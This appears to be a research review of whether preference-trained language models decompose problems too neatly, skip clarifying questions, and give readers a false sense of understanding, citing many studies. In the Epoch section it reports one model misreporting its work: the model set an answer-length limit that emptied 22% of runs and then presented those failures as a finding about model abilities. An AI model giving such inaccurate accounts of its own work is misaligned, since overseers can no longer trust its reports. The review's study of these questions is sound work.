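A list of causes that leaves out their interaction is incomplete, but it doesn't show that the model treats the causes as separate. Some answers do treat them that way. For example, "Hiring added 40% of the increase and zoning 35%" gives each cause its own share. If most of the increase came from the interaction between the two, that sentence is equally misleading in a bullet or a paragraph.

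A follow-up question can sometimes distinguish this error from an omission. After the model lists the causes, someone could ask what rents would have been without the cap. In the invented city, rent was 22 with both the boom and the cap, and 12 with the boom alone, so the right answer is 12. A model that subtracts only the 1 that the cap adds when there is no boom would answer 21. If the model answers 12, it could work out the interaction but left it out of the list. If it answers 21, rewriting the list as prose won't fix the problem.

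To find out whether the list caused the error, researchers would also have to require a list in some runs and prose of the same length in others, then ask the same follow-up. None of these format experiments did this with open questions about why something happened.

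## How models' answers to messy questions compare with human ones

We can show that an answer is too tidy by comparing it with the known structure of the problem or with people's answers to the same question. Most of the available comparisons are with people's answers. They suggest that models' answers contain more points, are arranged more predictably and rarely include clarifying questions. This is fairly good evidence that models' answers are generic, but weaker evidence that they make problems look more decomposable than they are, because these studies didn't count how often people or models explained how causes combine.

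### How many points, and which ones matter

Peer review is a good test because several people judge the same paper, and some of its weaknesses matter much more than others. In *GOODPOINT*, Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026) split human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, into separate points of criticism, then did the same with reviews written by models. They treated a point as important if more than one human reviewer had raised it and the paper's authors had accepted it and promised to act on it, either immediately or in later work. Papers with at least one important point had about six on average. The last column shows how often a randomly chosen point from a model's review matched one of the paper's important points.

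| Reviewer | Points per review | Points that matched an important one |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.7 | not reported |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.7 | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.8 | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 4.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.9 | 6.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, tuned on good human reviews | 4.2 | 13.8% |
| The same model after DPO | 5.7 | 9.3% |

GPT-5.2 made nearly four times as many points as a human reviewer, but a single reviewer may be the wrong comparison. Conference papers usually get three or four reviews, which together would make 17 to 23 points, including duplicates. GPT-5.2's extra points also add matches. At a match rate of 13%, its full review would contain two or three, while the tuned Qwen model's short review would contain about half of one. However, the paper's authors would have to find those two or three among 21 points.

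A model's points can still be valid when they don't match human ones. Thirteen researchers who assessed feedback on their own papers judged 72% of Gemini 3 Flash's points valid.

Because the researchers drew points at random, their test can't show whether a model put the most serious problem first or identified how the problems were related. If an experiment used the wrong data, for example, complaints about its sample size hardly matter, but counting the two criticisms gives them equal weight as separate points.

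The research group Epoch AI found a clearer failure to judge importance when it gave models its own work to do. Six models attempted 11 tasks with about the same background information a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, and worse at designing experiments and interpreting results. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, and then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

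Claude Fable 5.1's chart was too crowded to read, which is the opposite fault from tidiness, whereas Epoch's own designer drew a simple one. Newer models still fell short in November, when Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

These comparisons provide little evidence about whether preference training causes the problem. Epoch tested only finished models. Mun and colleagues followed one model, Qwen3 8B, through further training, but it was already a chat model when they started, so their experiment can't show why it originally made 21 points. The experiment does show that preference training doesn't always produce long lists. Their preference pairs favored valid criticism over invalid, and specific, essential criticism over vague or peripheral criticism, and the model trained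 on them made as many points as a human reviewer. DPO did raise the number from 4.2 to 5.7, perhaps because each DPO example combined all the reviews of a paper, while the earlier training examples used one reviewer's points at a time.

### Shared arguments and shared outlines

Public debates are closer to the question about rents, since they have no agreed answer. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays from two forums, the New York Times's Room for Debate and Boston Review, whose essays are longer, with essays by five leading models on the same questions. Another model extracted each essay's main and supporting arguments and judged which ones overlapped. An argument counted as unique if no other essay in its group (human or model) made substantially the same one.

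| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Unique main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Unique main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Unique supporting arguments where the main argument is the same, New York Times | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting paragraphs followed directly by a proposal, New York Times | 12.3% | 29.4% |
| Essays taking a strong side on a yes-or-no question, New York Times | 76.1% | 63.4% |

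Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene and giving up on total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers made this argument. Others wrote about religious purification, differences between cultures, or the advertising that created the obsession.

The gap between the models' and the humans' main arguments is probably exaggerated. Editors invited the human writers and had good reason to pick people who would disagree. The researchers also reduced each model's several essays to one representative argument, which removed its more unusual answers. When they asked the models for a varied set of essays instead, between 45% and 82% of a model's main arguments were unique, and Gemini exceeded the human rate. Even then, a typical model covered only about half of the arguments people had made.

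The supporting arguments are more relevant to decomposition. People tended to cite a particular case or a concrete remedy, such as bicycle lanes physically separated from traffic, while models tended toward general principles and cautious recommendations that balanced several interests. But the human arguments were not necessarily better at explaining interactions, because an argument can be original and specific and still treat a problem as a set of separate parts. In one of the specific human arguments that Kim and colleagues give as examples, the writer notes that over half of federal prisoners are there for drug offenses and blames a single cause, federal spending on drug enforcement.

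Kim and colleagues suggest that training for broadly acceptable answers might explain why the models' arguments are so similar. They had no versions of the models without this training to compare, but they tested six automatic evaluators, including two reward models trained on human preferences. All six favored essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones, though the difference was not statistically significant in one of 12 comparisons. When a person and a model had made the same main argument, both reward models favored the model's essay in every debate. Training models with such evaluators could well make their arguments more alike. However, the common arguments may simply have been stronger, as the study didn't measure their quality independently to rule this out.

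Models also reuse the order in which they cover a subject. Namuduri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *QUDsim*, measured this by treating each passage as the answer to an unstated question, such as "What were this person's greatest achievements?" Their procedure removes names and details, writes one or two such questions for each passage, and looks for sentences in a second text that answer them:

similarity of passage A to passage B = average, over A's questions, of (answering sentences in B / answering sentences in B's whole text)

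The similarity score combines figures calculated in both directions, so a passing mention isn't enough for a match. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote obituaries of different people that followed more similar outlines than those by human journalists. The models' stories also followed similar outlines. For example, Gemini wrote nearly the same plot for two prompts, one asking for a story in which the head of NASA tells the president why the flat Earth is a secret, and another changing the secret to the Earth being the center of the solar system.

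The study had only ten human texts. They averaged about 1,200 words, compared with 450 for the models' texts, so differences in length may have made them look less alike. The method's results also matched human annotations only modestly, and the annotators often disagreed with one another about which sentences answered a question.

A stock outline makes a model more likely to fit a problem to familiar headings, but an outline can include a passage on how the causes combine. Models also aren't tidier than people in every respect. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found that 76% of models' essays ended with a neat resolution, compared with 67% and 69% in two groups of human essays, a difference that could be due to chance. Models did spread rhetorical devices more evenly through their essays than the human writers did.

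*Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) compared the introductions of research papers with introductions that models wrote for the same papers. It labelled each passage by its function, such as establishing the subject or pointing out a gap in earlier work. Giving the models definitions of these functions made the organization of their introductions less like that of the human ones. The labels don't cover the reasoning inside a passage, so the study can't show whether the models' arguments were worse.

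### Style before and after tuning

Several studies compare the style of base models, which are trained only to predict text, with that of tuned chat models. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found less varied grammar and vocabulary in newer tuned models than in older base models, but other changes between generations could account for the difference.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared how much a model's continuation of a text differs from the human original with how much two consecutive passages by the same person ordinarily differ. According to *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), base models generally came closer to human writing than tuned ones in this kind of comparison. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarizes a similar result for Llama. In that experiment, tuned models also used present participial clauses two to five times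 as often as people. An example would be "The city limited building, driving up rents". The construction adds a consequence without showing whether it also depended on something else, such as the arrival of newcomers.

These results fit the idea that later training makes writing less human, but the task favors base models, which are trained to continue text. The comparisons also don't separate the effects of preference training from those of instruction tuning.

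Other grammatical evidence points the opposite way. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more negations and adverbial clauses in scientific text that models had paraphrased than in the originals. Adverbial clauses, such as those beginning with "if", "because" or "although", can express conditions, reasons and concessions, so models' prose has plenty of the grammar needed to describe interactions. But the models were rewriting human text, and the original writers may have worked out the relations that those clauses express.

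### Categories and causes

When a model sorts things into categories, it may favor categories that don't overlap. Some evidence comes from *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026), a study of ambiguous questions that divided ambiguity into types and compared the types models relied on with those in human annotations. Almost all of the ten models named "identity" more often than people did and "scope" much less often.

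"Who is Ben Stone?" is ambiguous about identity because several unrelated characters have that name, so its possible meanings are separate. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is ambiguous about scope because the answer could be Europe, the Western Front or a single battle, each of which contains the next. Models may therefore identify separate alternatives more readily than overlapping ones. This reading goes beyond what Su and Cardie claim, and it depends on another model, GPT-5, having classified the explanations correctly. The study included only finished models, most from 2024 or earlier, so it can't show whether preference training contributed to any such difference.

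*Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) offers indirect evidence about how models treat causes. It uses rhetorical structure theory, which represents a text as a tree of passages joined by relations such as cause, contrast and elaboration. Human texts had deeper trees, in which groups of passages supported larger points. Models' texts had flatter trees with more elaboration and cause relations. We would expect flatter trees from a writer who adds points one after another. But models clearly do state causal links, and a deep tree shows only how a text is organized, which may differ from how its subject is structured.

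A more direct comparison would ask a model and an expert to draw causal maps of the same problem, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A model's map can score well even if it leaves out how the causes interact. Suppose an expert's map of the rents question has an arrow to rents from each of the five factors, plus three more: strict zoning raises construction costs, high interest rates also raise them, and high rents discourage employers from hiring. The last arrow closes a feedback loop, since hiring raises rents. A model that draws only the first five arrows has made no false claims and found 62.5% of the expert's arrows. Its F1 score is 77%, even though it missed the only loop and every link between the factors.

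Even the expert's map leaves out the interaction between hiring and zoning in the invented city. Each would have an arrow to rents whether their effects added up to 3 points or combined to produce 12. The map needs a note or formula showing how the effects combine.

Comparisons of themes can go wrong in a similar way. If a researcher and a model both sort interviews under "jobs" and "housing", their themes match. Their accounts of the subject may still differ if the researcher filed half the interviews under both headings and the model filed each under only one. A score for matching themes would not detect this, so researchers would also have to compare how often the themes overlapped.

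### Qualifications that models keep or drop

A model can hedge heavily and still overgeneralize, because a hedge such as "this may vary by city" doesn't specify the conditions under which a broad claim holds. In Kim and colleagues' debates, models took strong positions less often than people did, but their supporting arguments were broader.

Dates also limit a claim. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, models often removed dates when asked to improve human text. Without its dates, "Rents rose between 2015 and 2019" becomes "rents rose", which may no longer be true. GPT-6 Astra also overgeneralized in Epoch's pilot experiment when it turned a fault in one setup into a claim about what models can do. Neither result includes a comparison with the same model without preference training.

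### Answering without asking what was meant

A user who asks why "the city's" rents rose may mean a particular city, or may mean asking rents rather than what existing tenants pay. If the model guesses, it settles part of the problem before the analysis starts.

Su and Cardie tested this with 1,000 short factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Most models flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each one was ambiguous. But when simply asked the questions, the models almost always answered, and even the Claude models asked for clarification in only about 5% of ambiguous cases. The models asked for clarification even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

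The gap between recognizing ambiguity and acting on it may be smaller than this suggests. Most models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct answers came from a general tendency to say "ambiguous". Asking about every ambiguity would also be tiresome, and a model can sometimes do better by answering for each likely meaning.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on whether preference training is responsible. The researchers took conversations in which one person gave another emotional support, and had a model write each of the supporter's messages given the conversation up to that point. They then compared how often models and people asked a clarifying question, asked a follow-up question, or simply acknowledged what the other person had said.

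To isolate the effect of training, the researchers instruction-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on example conversations, then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), and tested ten versions from each stage. The model's agreement with people about when to use each of three kinds of message showed no trend during instruction tuning. It fell steadily for all three during DPO, with a correlation between training steps and agreement of −0.78 for clarifying questions, though the totals are less clear.

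| | Human supporters | Instruction-tuned model | Same model after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Messages that only acknowledge | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Messages with a clarifying question | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Agreement with people on when to clarify (κ) | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

After DPO, the model asked slightly more clarifying questions, but both rates are so low that the difference could be chance. The margins of error on the model's two agreement figures are larger than the figures themselves. DPO also started from the instruction-tuned version that agreed best with people, so some decline in agreement was likely anyway. That starting point wouldn't easily explain a steady fall across ten versions, but all ten came from a single training run.

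A second comparison, on Llama models trained with real human feedback, supports the main finding. Averaged over the three kinds of message, PPO reduced frequency by 7% and agreement with people by 39%, while DPO reduced frequency by 12% and agreement by 42.5%. Preference training therefore seems to have affected when models used these messages much more than how often.

The training data may explain this. In UltraFeedback, the collection used for the Mistral model, 13.8% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. Movva and colleagues found that in HH-RLHF, answers that gave direct advice also tended to beat answers that asked a clarifying question. Shaikh and colleagues point out that preference data usually covers a single exchange, so a question gets no credit for the better answer it would have made possible later.

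Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions didn't fix its timing. It asked follow-up questions in 42% of messages, well above the human rate, but its agreement with people on when to ask remained low. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) also found poor timing in a tuned model that had to work out what a speaker was referring to. The model asked a question in 52% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 74% of the ambiguous ones. Its accuracy was slightly lower than if it had never asked. After training on the task, one version asked in all of the ambiguous cases and none of the clear ones.

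Preference training can also teach a model when to ask clarifying questions. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes earlier work that simulated the rest of the conversation, scored each clarifying question by the accuracy of the final answer, and used DPO to train a model to ask only when necessary. So the decline that Shaikh and colleagues found probably comes from what the preference data rewarded, and different data could reverse it.

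Larger models may also need less correction. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found that larger models handled ambiguity better than smaller ones, although most models still asked too few clarifying questions as conversations grew longer. Models trained for explicit reasoning had no consistent advantage.

### A direct test

A direct test of whether preference training makes models understate interactions would need problems with known structures and several versions of one model. It could work as follows:

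1. Simulate a few hundred cities with a formula for rents, and vary which factors interact and how strongly. In some cities, the factors should simply add up.
2. Describe each city in ordinary prose, with enough figures to reveal any interactions, and ask why its rents rose. The question shouldn't mention interactions or ask for a list.
3. Put the same questions to a base model, to its instruction-tuned version and to its preference-trained version, with the same word limit.
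4. Have readers who don't know which version wrote an answer record each interaction it states, whether in a bullet or a paragraph. The answer has to say how the factors combine, so "these factors are interrelated" wouldn't count.

The scoring should also penalize invented interactions:

score = share of real interactions stated − share of absent interactions stated

Five factors make ten pairs. If three of those pairs interact, a plain list of the five factors scores zero because it includes no interactions. An answer that lists every pair as interacting also scores zero, because it gets the three real interactions right but the other seven pairs wrong. An answer with two of the real interactions and one false one scores 2/3 − 1/7, or about 0.52.

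The key comparison is between the instruction-tuned and preference-trained versions, because the base model's score would depend partly on the sample answers in its prompt. If the score falls after preference training, a follow-up question about rents without the cap would show whether the model had missed the interaction or only left it out of its answer.

The researchers could test whether raters' preference for structured answers caused the fall by training another copy of the instruction-tuned model on preference pairs in which the more structured answer wins only half the time. They should also give the questions to housing experts under the same word limit, because the experts may leave out just as many interactions.

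The test would need nearly 400 real interactions for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share that the model states, at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if several came from the same answer.

Earlier studies have done parts of this test. Shaikh and colleagues compared successive versions of one model, but they measured questions and acknowledgments, not explanations of causes. Panossian's experiment with equations included no untuned models, and in the work on written causal graphs, the models were told how to set out their reasoning. None of these studies scored the interactions between causes that a model mentions unprompted when asked why something happened.

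If the test used simulated cities, a model given a page of figures might treat the question as a calculation and answer more carefully than it would if a user casually asked about rents. The test should therefore also include everyday questions about well-documented interactions, such as drugs that are safe alone but dangerous together.

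## Effects on what readers understand

An answer that leaves out how causes combine misleads readers only if they don't work out the connection themselves. Most of the relevant research addresses this only indirectly. People overrate how well they understand how things work, and AI-written explanations can strengthen their sense of understanding. But headings and other signs of organization also help people remember and use what they read. None of the experiments described below compared list and prose versions of the same AI answer by testing how well readers understood the way its parts relate.

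Feeling that one understands something is different from being able to explain or use it. Researchers could have people read an answer about rising rents, then measure each of these three with a separate question.

| Measure | Question for the reader |
|---|---|
| Felt understanding | How well do you understand why rents rose, from 1 to 7? |
| Recall | Which causes did the answer give? |
| Explanation | How did the zoning code raise rents, step by step? |
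| Prediction | What would rent have been without the cap on building? |
| Application | Would lifting a cap lower rents in a town that is losing jobs? |

A reader could give a high rating, name every cause and still get the last two wrong.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices, an effect known as the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and used it to rate how well they understood 48 items such as zippers and can openers. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding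 of an item lower after trying to explain it than before.

The overestimate was larger for causal mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated the illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people.

Explaining why rents rose means explaining a mechanism, but a reader can learn a list of five causes as five separate facts and may then assume they understand the mechanism too. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may make a similar mistake with devices, confusing knowing how to operate one with knowing how its parts interact.

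The illusion of explanatory depth is weaker evidence about chatbots than it first appears. Studies measure it by comparing two self-ratings, so the size of the drop doesn't show how much people actually knew. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so ratings can drop even if people haven't found a gap in their knowledge of the item itself. Rozenblit and Keil's participants overrated their understanding before they had read anything, so tidy text can't have caused the illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that easy access to AI will enlarge it because people may mistake what they can quickly look up for what they know, but this is a prediction rather than an experimental result.

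*How causal information affects decisions* reports that attention to causal connections can also reduce how much people overestimate their understanding, by revealing gaps in it. If so, an answer that explains how causes combine might teach readers more but leave them less satisfied with their understanding, and a rater could then prefer an answer that taught less.

### Which explanations people find satisfying

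People often prefer simple explanations. Lombrozo (2007) told participants about an alien with two symptoms, which could come from one disease that causes both or from two diseases that cause one each. Participants favored the single disease unless the pair was at least ten times more probable. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker* describes an earlier experiment about a woman who had gained weight and felt tired and nauseous. People preferred pregnancy, which explains all three symptoms, to a combination of too little exercise, mononucleosis and a stomach virus.

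This preference would draw people to a single explanation, such as "greedy landlords", rather than to the typical chatbot answer. A list of five separate causes is more like the three ailments than the pregnancy. The single explanation can leave out just as much as the list. Preferring simplicity is also often sensible, since a simple rule is less likely to fit noise.

With real questions, people often prefer explanations with more causes. Zemla and colleagues (2017) asked why China's population wasn't falling after 35 years of the one-child policy. Participants preferred an answer that gave three reasons (some groups were exempt, people were living longer, and richer couples could pay the fine) to answers that gave only some of them. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, reconcile the two results by proposing that people want an explanation to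 be as complex as the event it explains.

In the first of four studies, 286 people read about events such as a university's successful year, described with either one detail or three. They rated how complex a satisfying explanation would be on a nine-point scale, averaging 5.59 for the three-detail versions and 4.95 for the one-detail versions. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, so the complexity people expected only loosely tracked the number of details. Later studies found the same pattern when people wrote or judged explanations.

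If people expect an explanation to be as complex as the event, they shouldn't be easily satisfied with an oversimplified answer about rents. But most of these studies measure complexity by counting details or causes. The longer answer about China joins its reasons with "Also", with no indication of whether they affect one another. A list of five causes could seem complex enough for a complex event while leaving out every interaction. People may still appreciate connections between ideas. Lim and Oppenheimer cite meta-analyses by O'Keefe in which people favored arguments that refuted an opposing view over arguments that only acknowledged it.

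Irrelevant detail can also make an explanation more satisfying. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) summarizes experiments in which participants rated psychology explanations higher when they contained neuroscience that added nothing to the logic. The effect was strongest for bad explanations. Hopkins and colleagues (2016) extended this finding to six sciences by adding irrelevant terms from the next more basic field, such as chemistry for a question in biology. On average, participants could still tell good explanations from circular ones. When Weisberg and colleagues asked 82 people which methods would help answer a scientific question, most choices were reasonable. People tended to choose methods from the same field or the next more basic one, and did not always choose methods from physics.

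A reductive explanation describes something in terms of smaller or more basic parts, but it can still include how those parts interact, so preferring reductive explanations doesn't mean preferring false decomposition. Weisberg and colleagues also mention that people prefer explanations that include a label for the phenomenon, even an empty one, which is closer to chatbot formatting. A bold label such as "Supply-side constraints" above a sentence about zoning might have the same effect, though the experiments they cite did not test bold labels.

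### Nguyen's argument about clarity

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, explains why a feeling of understanding could do harm even to careful people. His argument runs as follows:

1. People have limited time and attention, so they need some signal that they have thought about a question enough.
2. One such signal is the sense of clarity, the feeling that normally comes with understanding. Confusion signals that they should keep going.
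3. Clarity and understanding can come apart. They have to, because checking for full understanding would take the long investigation that the signal is meant to save.
4. Anything that produces the feeling without the understanding can therefore end an inquiry before the person finds the flaws.
5. Someone who doesn't care about accuracy has an advantage in producing it, because they can design a system of ideas purely to feel clear.

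Nguyen argues that understanding involves seeing how facts connect and having a model for predicting, classifying and explaining. An imitation of understanding should therefore make people feel that the facts fit together and that explanations come easily.

Nguyen's first example is the conspiracy theory, in which every event fits one story and contrary evidence is treated as further proof of the plot. His second is the way institutions reduce values to numbers. At one university where he worked, students' scores on a multiple-choice test counted toward a critical thinking outcome for the class. The class results supported claims about the department, which in turn supported claims about the university's core values. Entering new scores updated every level, and this gave Nguyen a sense of grasping connections whether or not the scores captured a good education.

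A metric or an answer can mislead people without anyone intending it to. Universities, for example, have good reasons to keep records, and Nguyen suggests that if a metric survives because people find it appealing, that appeal becomes part of its function. Nguyen doesn't discuss chatbots, but preference training selects answers in a comparable way. If raters choose answers that feel clear, training will favor those answers whether or not they help readers understand.

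The argument only partly fits bulleted lists, because a falsely decomposed answer makes too few connections, while a conspiracy theory makes too many. If people recognize understanding by a sense of connection, a list of causes might feel incomplete and lead them to ask another question. The university's scores are a closer match, because adding up separate results looks like connecting them but doesn't show how teaching in one class affects learning in another.

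Nguyen calls his central claim a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. The supporting evidence he cites is mainly about fluency, which is how easily people process information. People are more likely to believe statements that are familiar or printed in a legible font. But Reber and Unkelbach, whom he also cites, calculated that fluency is a useful guide to truth when most of the statements a person encounters are true. Readers of a mostly accurate chatbot might therefore do well to trust clear answers. Lists that are easy to read may lead them into error, but are also convenient.

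### When organization helps people learn

Research on textbooks and other instructional writing offers some support for structured answers, and much of it tests what readers can do rather than asking how they feel. In *Signaling Techniques That Increase the Understandability of Expository Prose*, Loman and Mayer (1983) gave students science passages with or without preview sentences, headings and phrases that marked logical links. Students who read the passages with these signals remembered more of the important concepts and produced better solutions to new problems.

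Later work supports the general result. *A Meta-Analysis of How Signaling Affects Learning with Media* (Schneider, Beege and colleagues, 2018) combined 103 studies of cues that point out important material or show how it is organized. The cues improved memory by about half a standard deviation and the ability to apply the material by about a third of a standard deviation. Many studies used highlighted pictures or animations, so the figures don't apply directly to a page of text.

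Signals seem to help readers mainly with the information they mark. Lorch's 1989 review, *Text-Signaling Devices and Their Effects on Reading and Memory Processes*, found that readers remembered signaled information better, while their memory for the rest was often unchanged. A bulleted list of causes marks each cause, so it may help readers remember the causes without helping them learn how they combine. A heading such as "Why the cap mattered only after the boom" would mark the relation between causes. Loman and Mayer's signals included phrases that marked such relations, so their result doesn't show that headings alone improve problem solving.

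In *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (1996), the best-known study of how connections within a text affect understanding, McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues gave students one of four versions of a science text. One version had clearer links between sentences, one had headings and sentences tying each paragraph to the topic, one had both, and one had neither. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the version with both. Students who knew more did better with the version with neither on tasks that required deeper understanding, such as drawing inferences and solving problems, but not on recalling the text. The researchers argue that the gaps made informed readers work out the missing connections for themselves.

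O'Reilly and McNamara (2007) narrowed this result in *Reversing the Reverse Cohesion Effect*. Among college students with good background knowledge, only the less skilled readers benefited from text that left connections unstated. The skilled readers did better when the text stated them.

These experiments separate smoothness from ease of scanning, which complaints about tidy answers tend to merge. The "smooth" text in them states more of the relations between ideas. A short list of causes is easy to scan but states almost none, so by that measure it is rough. A housing economist might fill in the list's gaps and learn from the effort, but a newcomer, who is more likely to ask a chatbot why rents rose, would probably do better with the connections written out.

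### Learning from a chatbot or from a web search

The largest experiments on learning from AI answers compare it with learning from web search. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. In the basic design, people learned about a practical subject from a chatbot or ordinary search results, then wrote advice for a friend.

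*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of the designs. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden. In the second, 1,979 people received the same results, presented either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview, so that both groups used the same platform.

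According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), people who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning than people who used web search, put less thought into the advice they wrote, and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was also shorter and more similar from person to person. In a separate experiment, 1,501 people who didn't know where the advice came from rated it less helpful and less informative than advice based on web search, and were less willing to follow it.

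The second experiment is the most useful here because both groups had the same facts available. Evidently, a summary can affect what people write even when it leaves nothing out. *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad's account for general readers, attributes the difference to friction. Searchers have to open pages, interpret them and put the pieces together, while a chatbot does that work for the user. If this is right, a well-connected essay from a chatbot could have the same drawback as a list, since the user doesn't have to put either one together.

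Participants had to apply what they had read to write advice, so these experiments go beyond self-ratings. But short, conventional gardening advice may be sound, and participants did not have to predict what would happen if, for example, a gardener watered less but added shade. They were also paid a fixed amount regardless of the quality of their advice, so some may have done as little as they could, whereas someone planning a real garden might have read further.

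The experiments also partly test Nguyen's argument. As it predicts, people who received a ready-made answer stopped sooner. Even when a chatbot gave web links alongside its summaries, people had little motivation to explore the original sources, according to Melumad. But the chatbot users also reported learning less. If a false sense of understanding had made them stop, they should have rated their knowledge highly. They may instead have decided that they knew enough to write the advice. The result weakens Nguyen's explanation but doesn't refute it, because asking people how much they learned doesn't directly measure how clear the subject seems to them.

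Other studies find different gaps between people's feelings and their test results. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported greater cognitive engagement but did worse on a test than students who studied by traditional methods. *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (Divekar, Guerra and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with search among 20 people. The chatbot led to richer interactions but not to broadly better learning, though a study this small could easily have missed a difference.

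Results from education are often more favorable. *The calculator analogy* reports that four large meta-analyses published in 2025 generally found positive effects of language models on achievement and reasoning. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a 2026 meta-analysis of randomized trials, found that language models used as personalized learning aids raised students' test scores by about half a standard deviation. That estimate combines 12 studies with 955 participants and has very low certainty. The effect expected in a new study ranges from a large loss to a very large gain.

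The findings of these trials and of the search experiments may both be right. A tutor that asks questions and responds to mistakes makes the student do some of the work, whereas a finished summary doesn't. Students could also learn less from a chatbot than from a web search and still learn more than they would with no help.

### Ratings of AI explanations

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) measured how well people felt they understood an AI system and how much they trusted its predictions. They showed 128 people charts that explain the predictions of other AI systems, such as a heatmap of a circuit board showing where a model had detected a possible defect. Each person saw seven charts both with and without an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol, and the order of the two conditions was random. With the explanations, average agreement with the statement "I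 understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most.

The explanations had six headed parts, including "How to Read It" and "Implication". But they were compared with a chart that had no explanation, so the headings may have contributed nothing. The study didn't test comprehension. Readers may well have learned something, since they now knew what the colors meant. But the text beside the heatmap included a warning that the heatmap showed where the model had found an anomaly, not why. Someone could learn to read the chart from that text and still have little idea how the model works.

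Two of the seven charts also present a decomposition of their own, because they used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs in amounts that add up to the total. In the invented city where rent rose from 10 to 22 under a hiring boom and a cap on building, SHAP would attribute 6.5 points of the rise to the boom and 5.5 to the cap, measured from a city with neither. These are the same averages that analysis of variance gives. A reader could understand an explanation of that chart perfectly and still conclude that lifting the cap would lower rent by 5.5, when it would actually lower it by 10. Only a question about that prediction would reveal the mistake.

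### Tests of how the parts relate

*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether readers grasp structure. Its method merges the reasoning in 12 answers to one question, taken from several models, into a graph that shows which steps support which and how many answers contain each step. Eighteen student volunteers each examined six sets of explanations: two graphs, two vote counts, each with its 12 original answers, and two transcripts of debates between models. The students had to find the central step behind the majority's answer and the point where the competing answers diverged.

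| Format | Accuracy | Median time per question | Median effort, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 82% | 3.4 minutes | 2.5 |
| Vote counts and original answers | 82% | 5.1 minutes | 4 |
| Debate transcript | 79% | 4.4 minutes | 3 |

Fourteen of the 18 students said they would prefer to use the graphs, the most structured format, in future. There is no sign that they understood less from the graphs. The graphs also saved them time, which is a benefit even if accuracy stayed the same.

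The study is too small to show that the formats are equally good. Students saw only 36 examples in each format, so one format could be ten points better without the test reliably detecting it. The graph also omitted much of the text that the other formats included, which may explain the time saved. And unlike a plain bulleted list, it explicitly showed the links between steps.

An experiment on learning from videos compared AI summaries, in either ordinary text or mind maps, with no summary. According to the review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, both kinds of summary improved scores on an immediate test. This supports giving learners an organized overview. It doesn't show whether they could work out what would happen if one part changed, which is the ability that an answer should impair if it makes the parts look more separate than they are.

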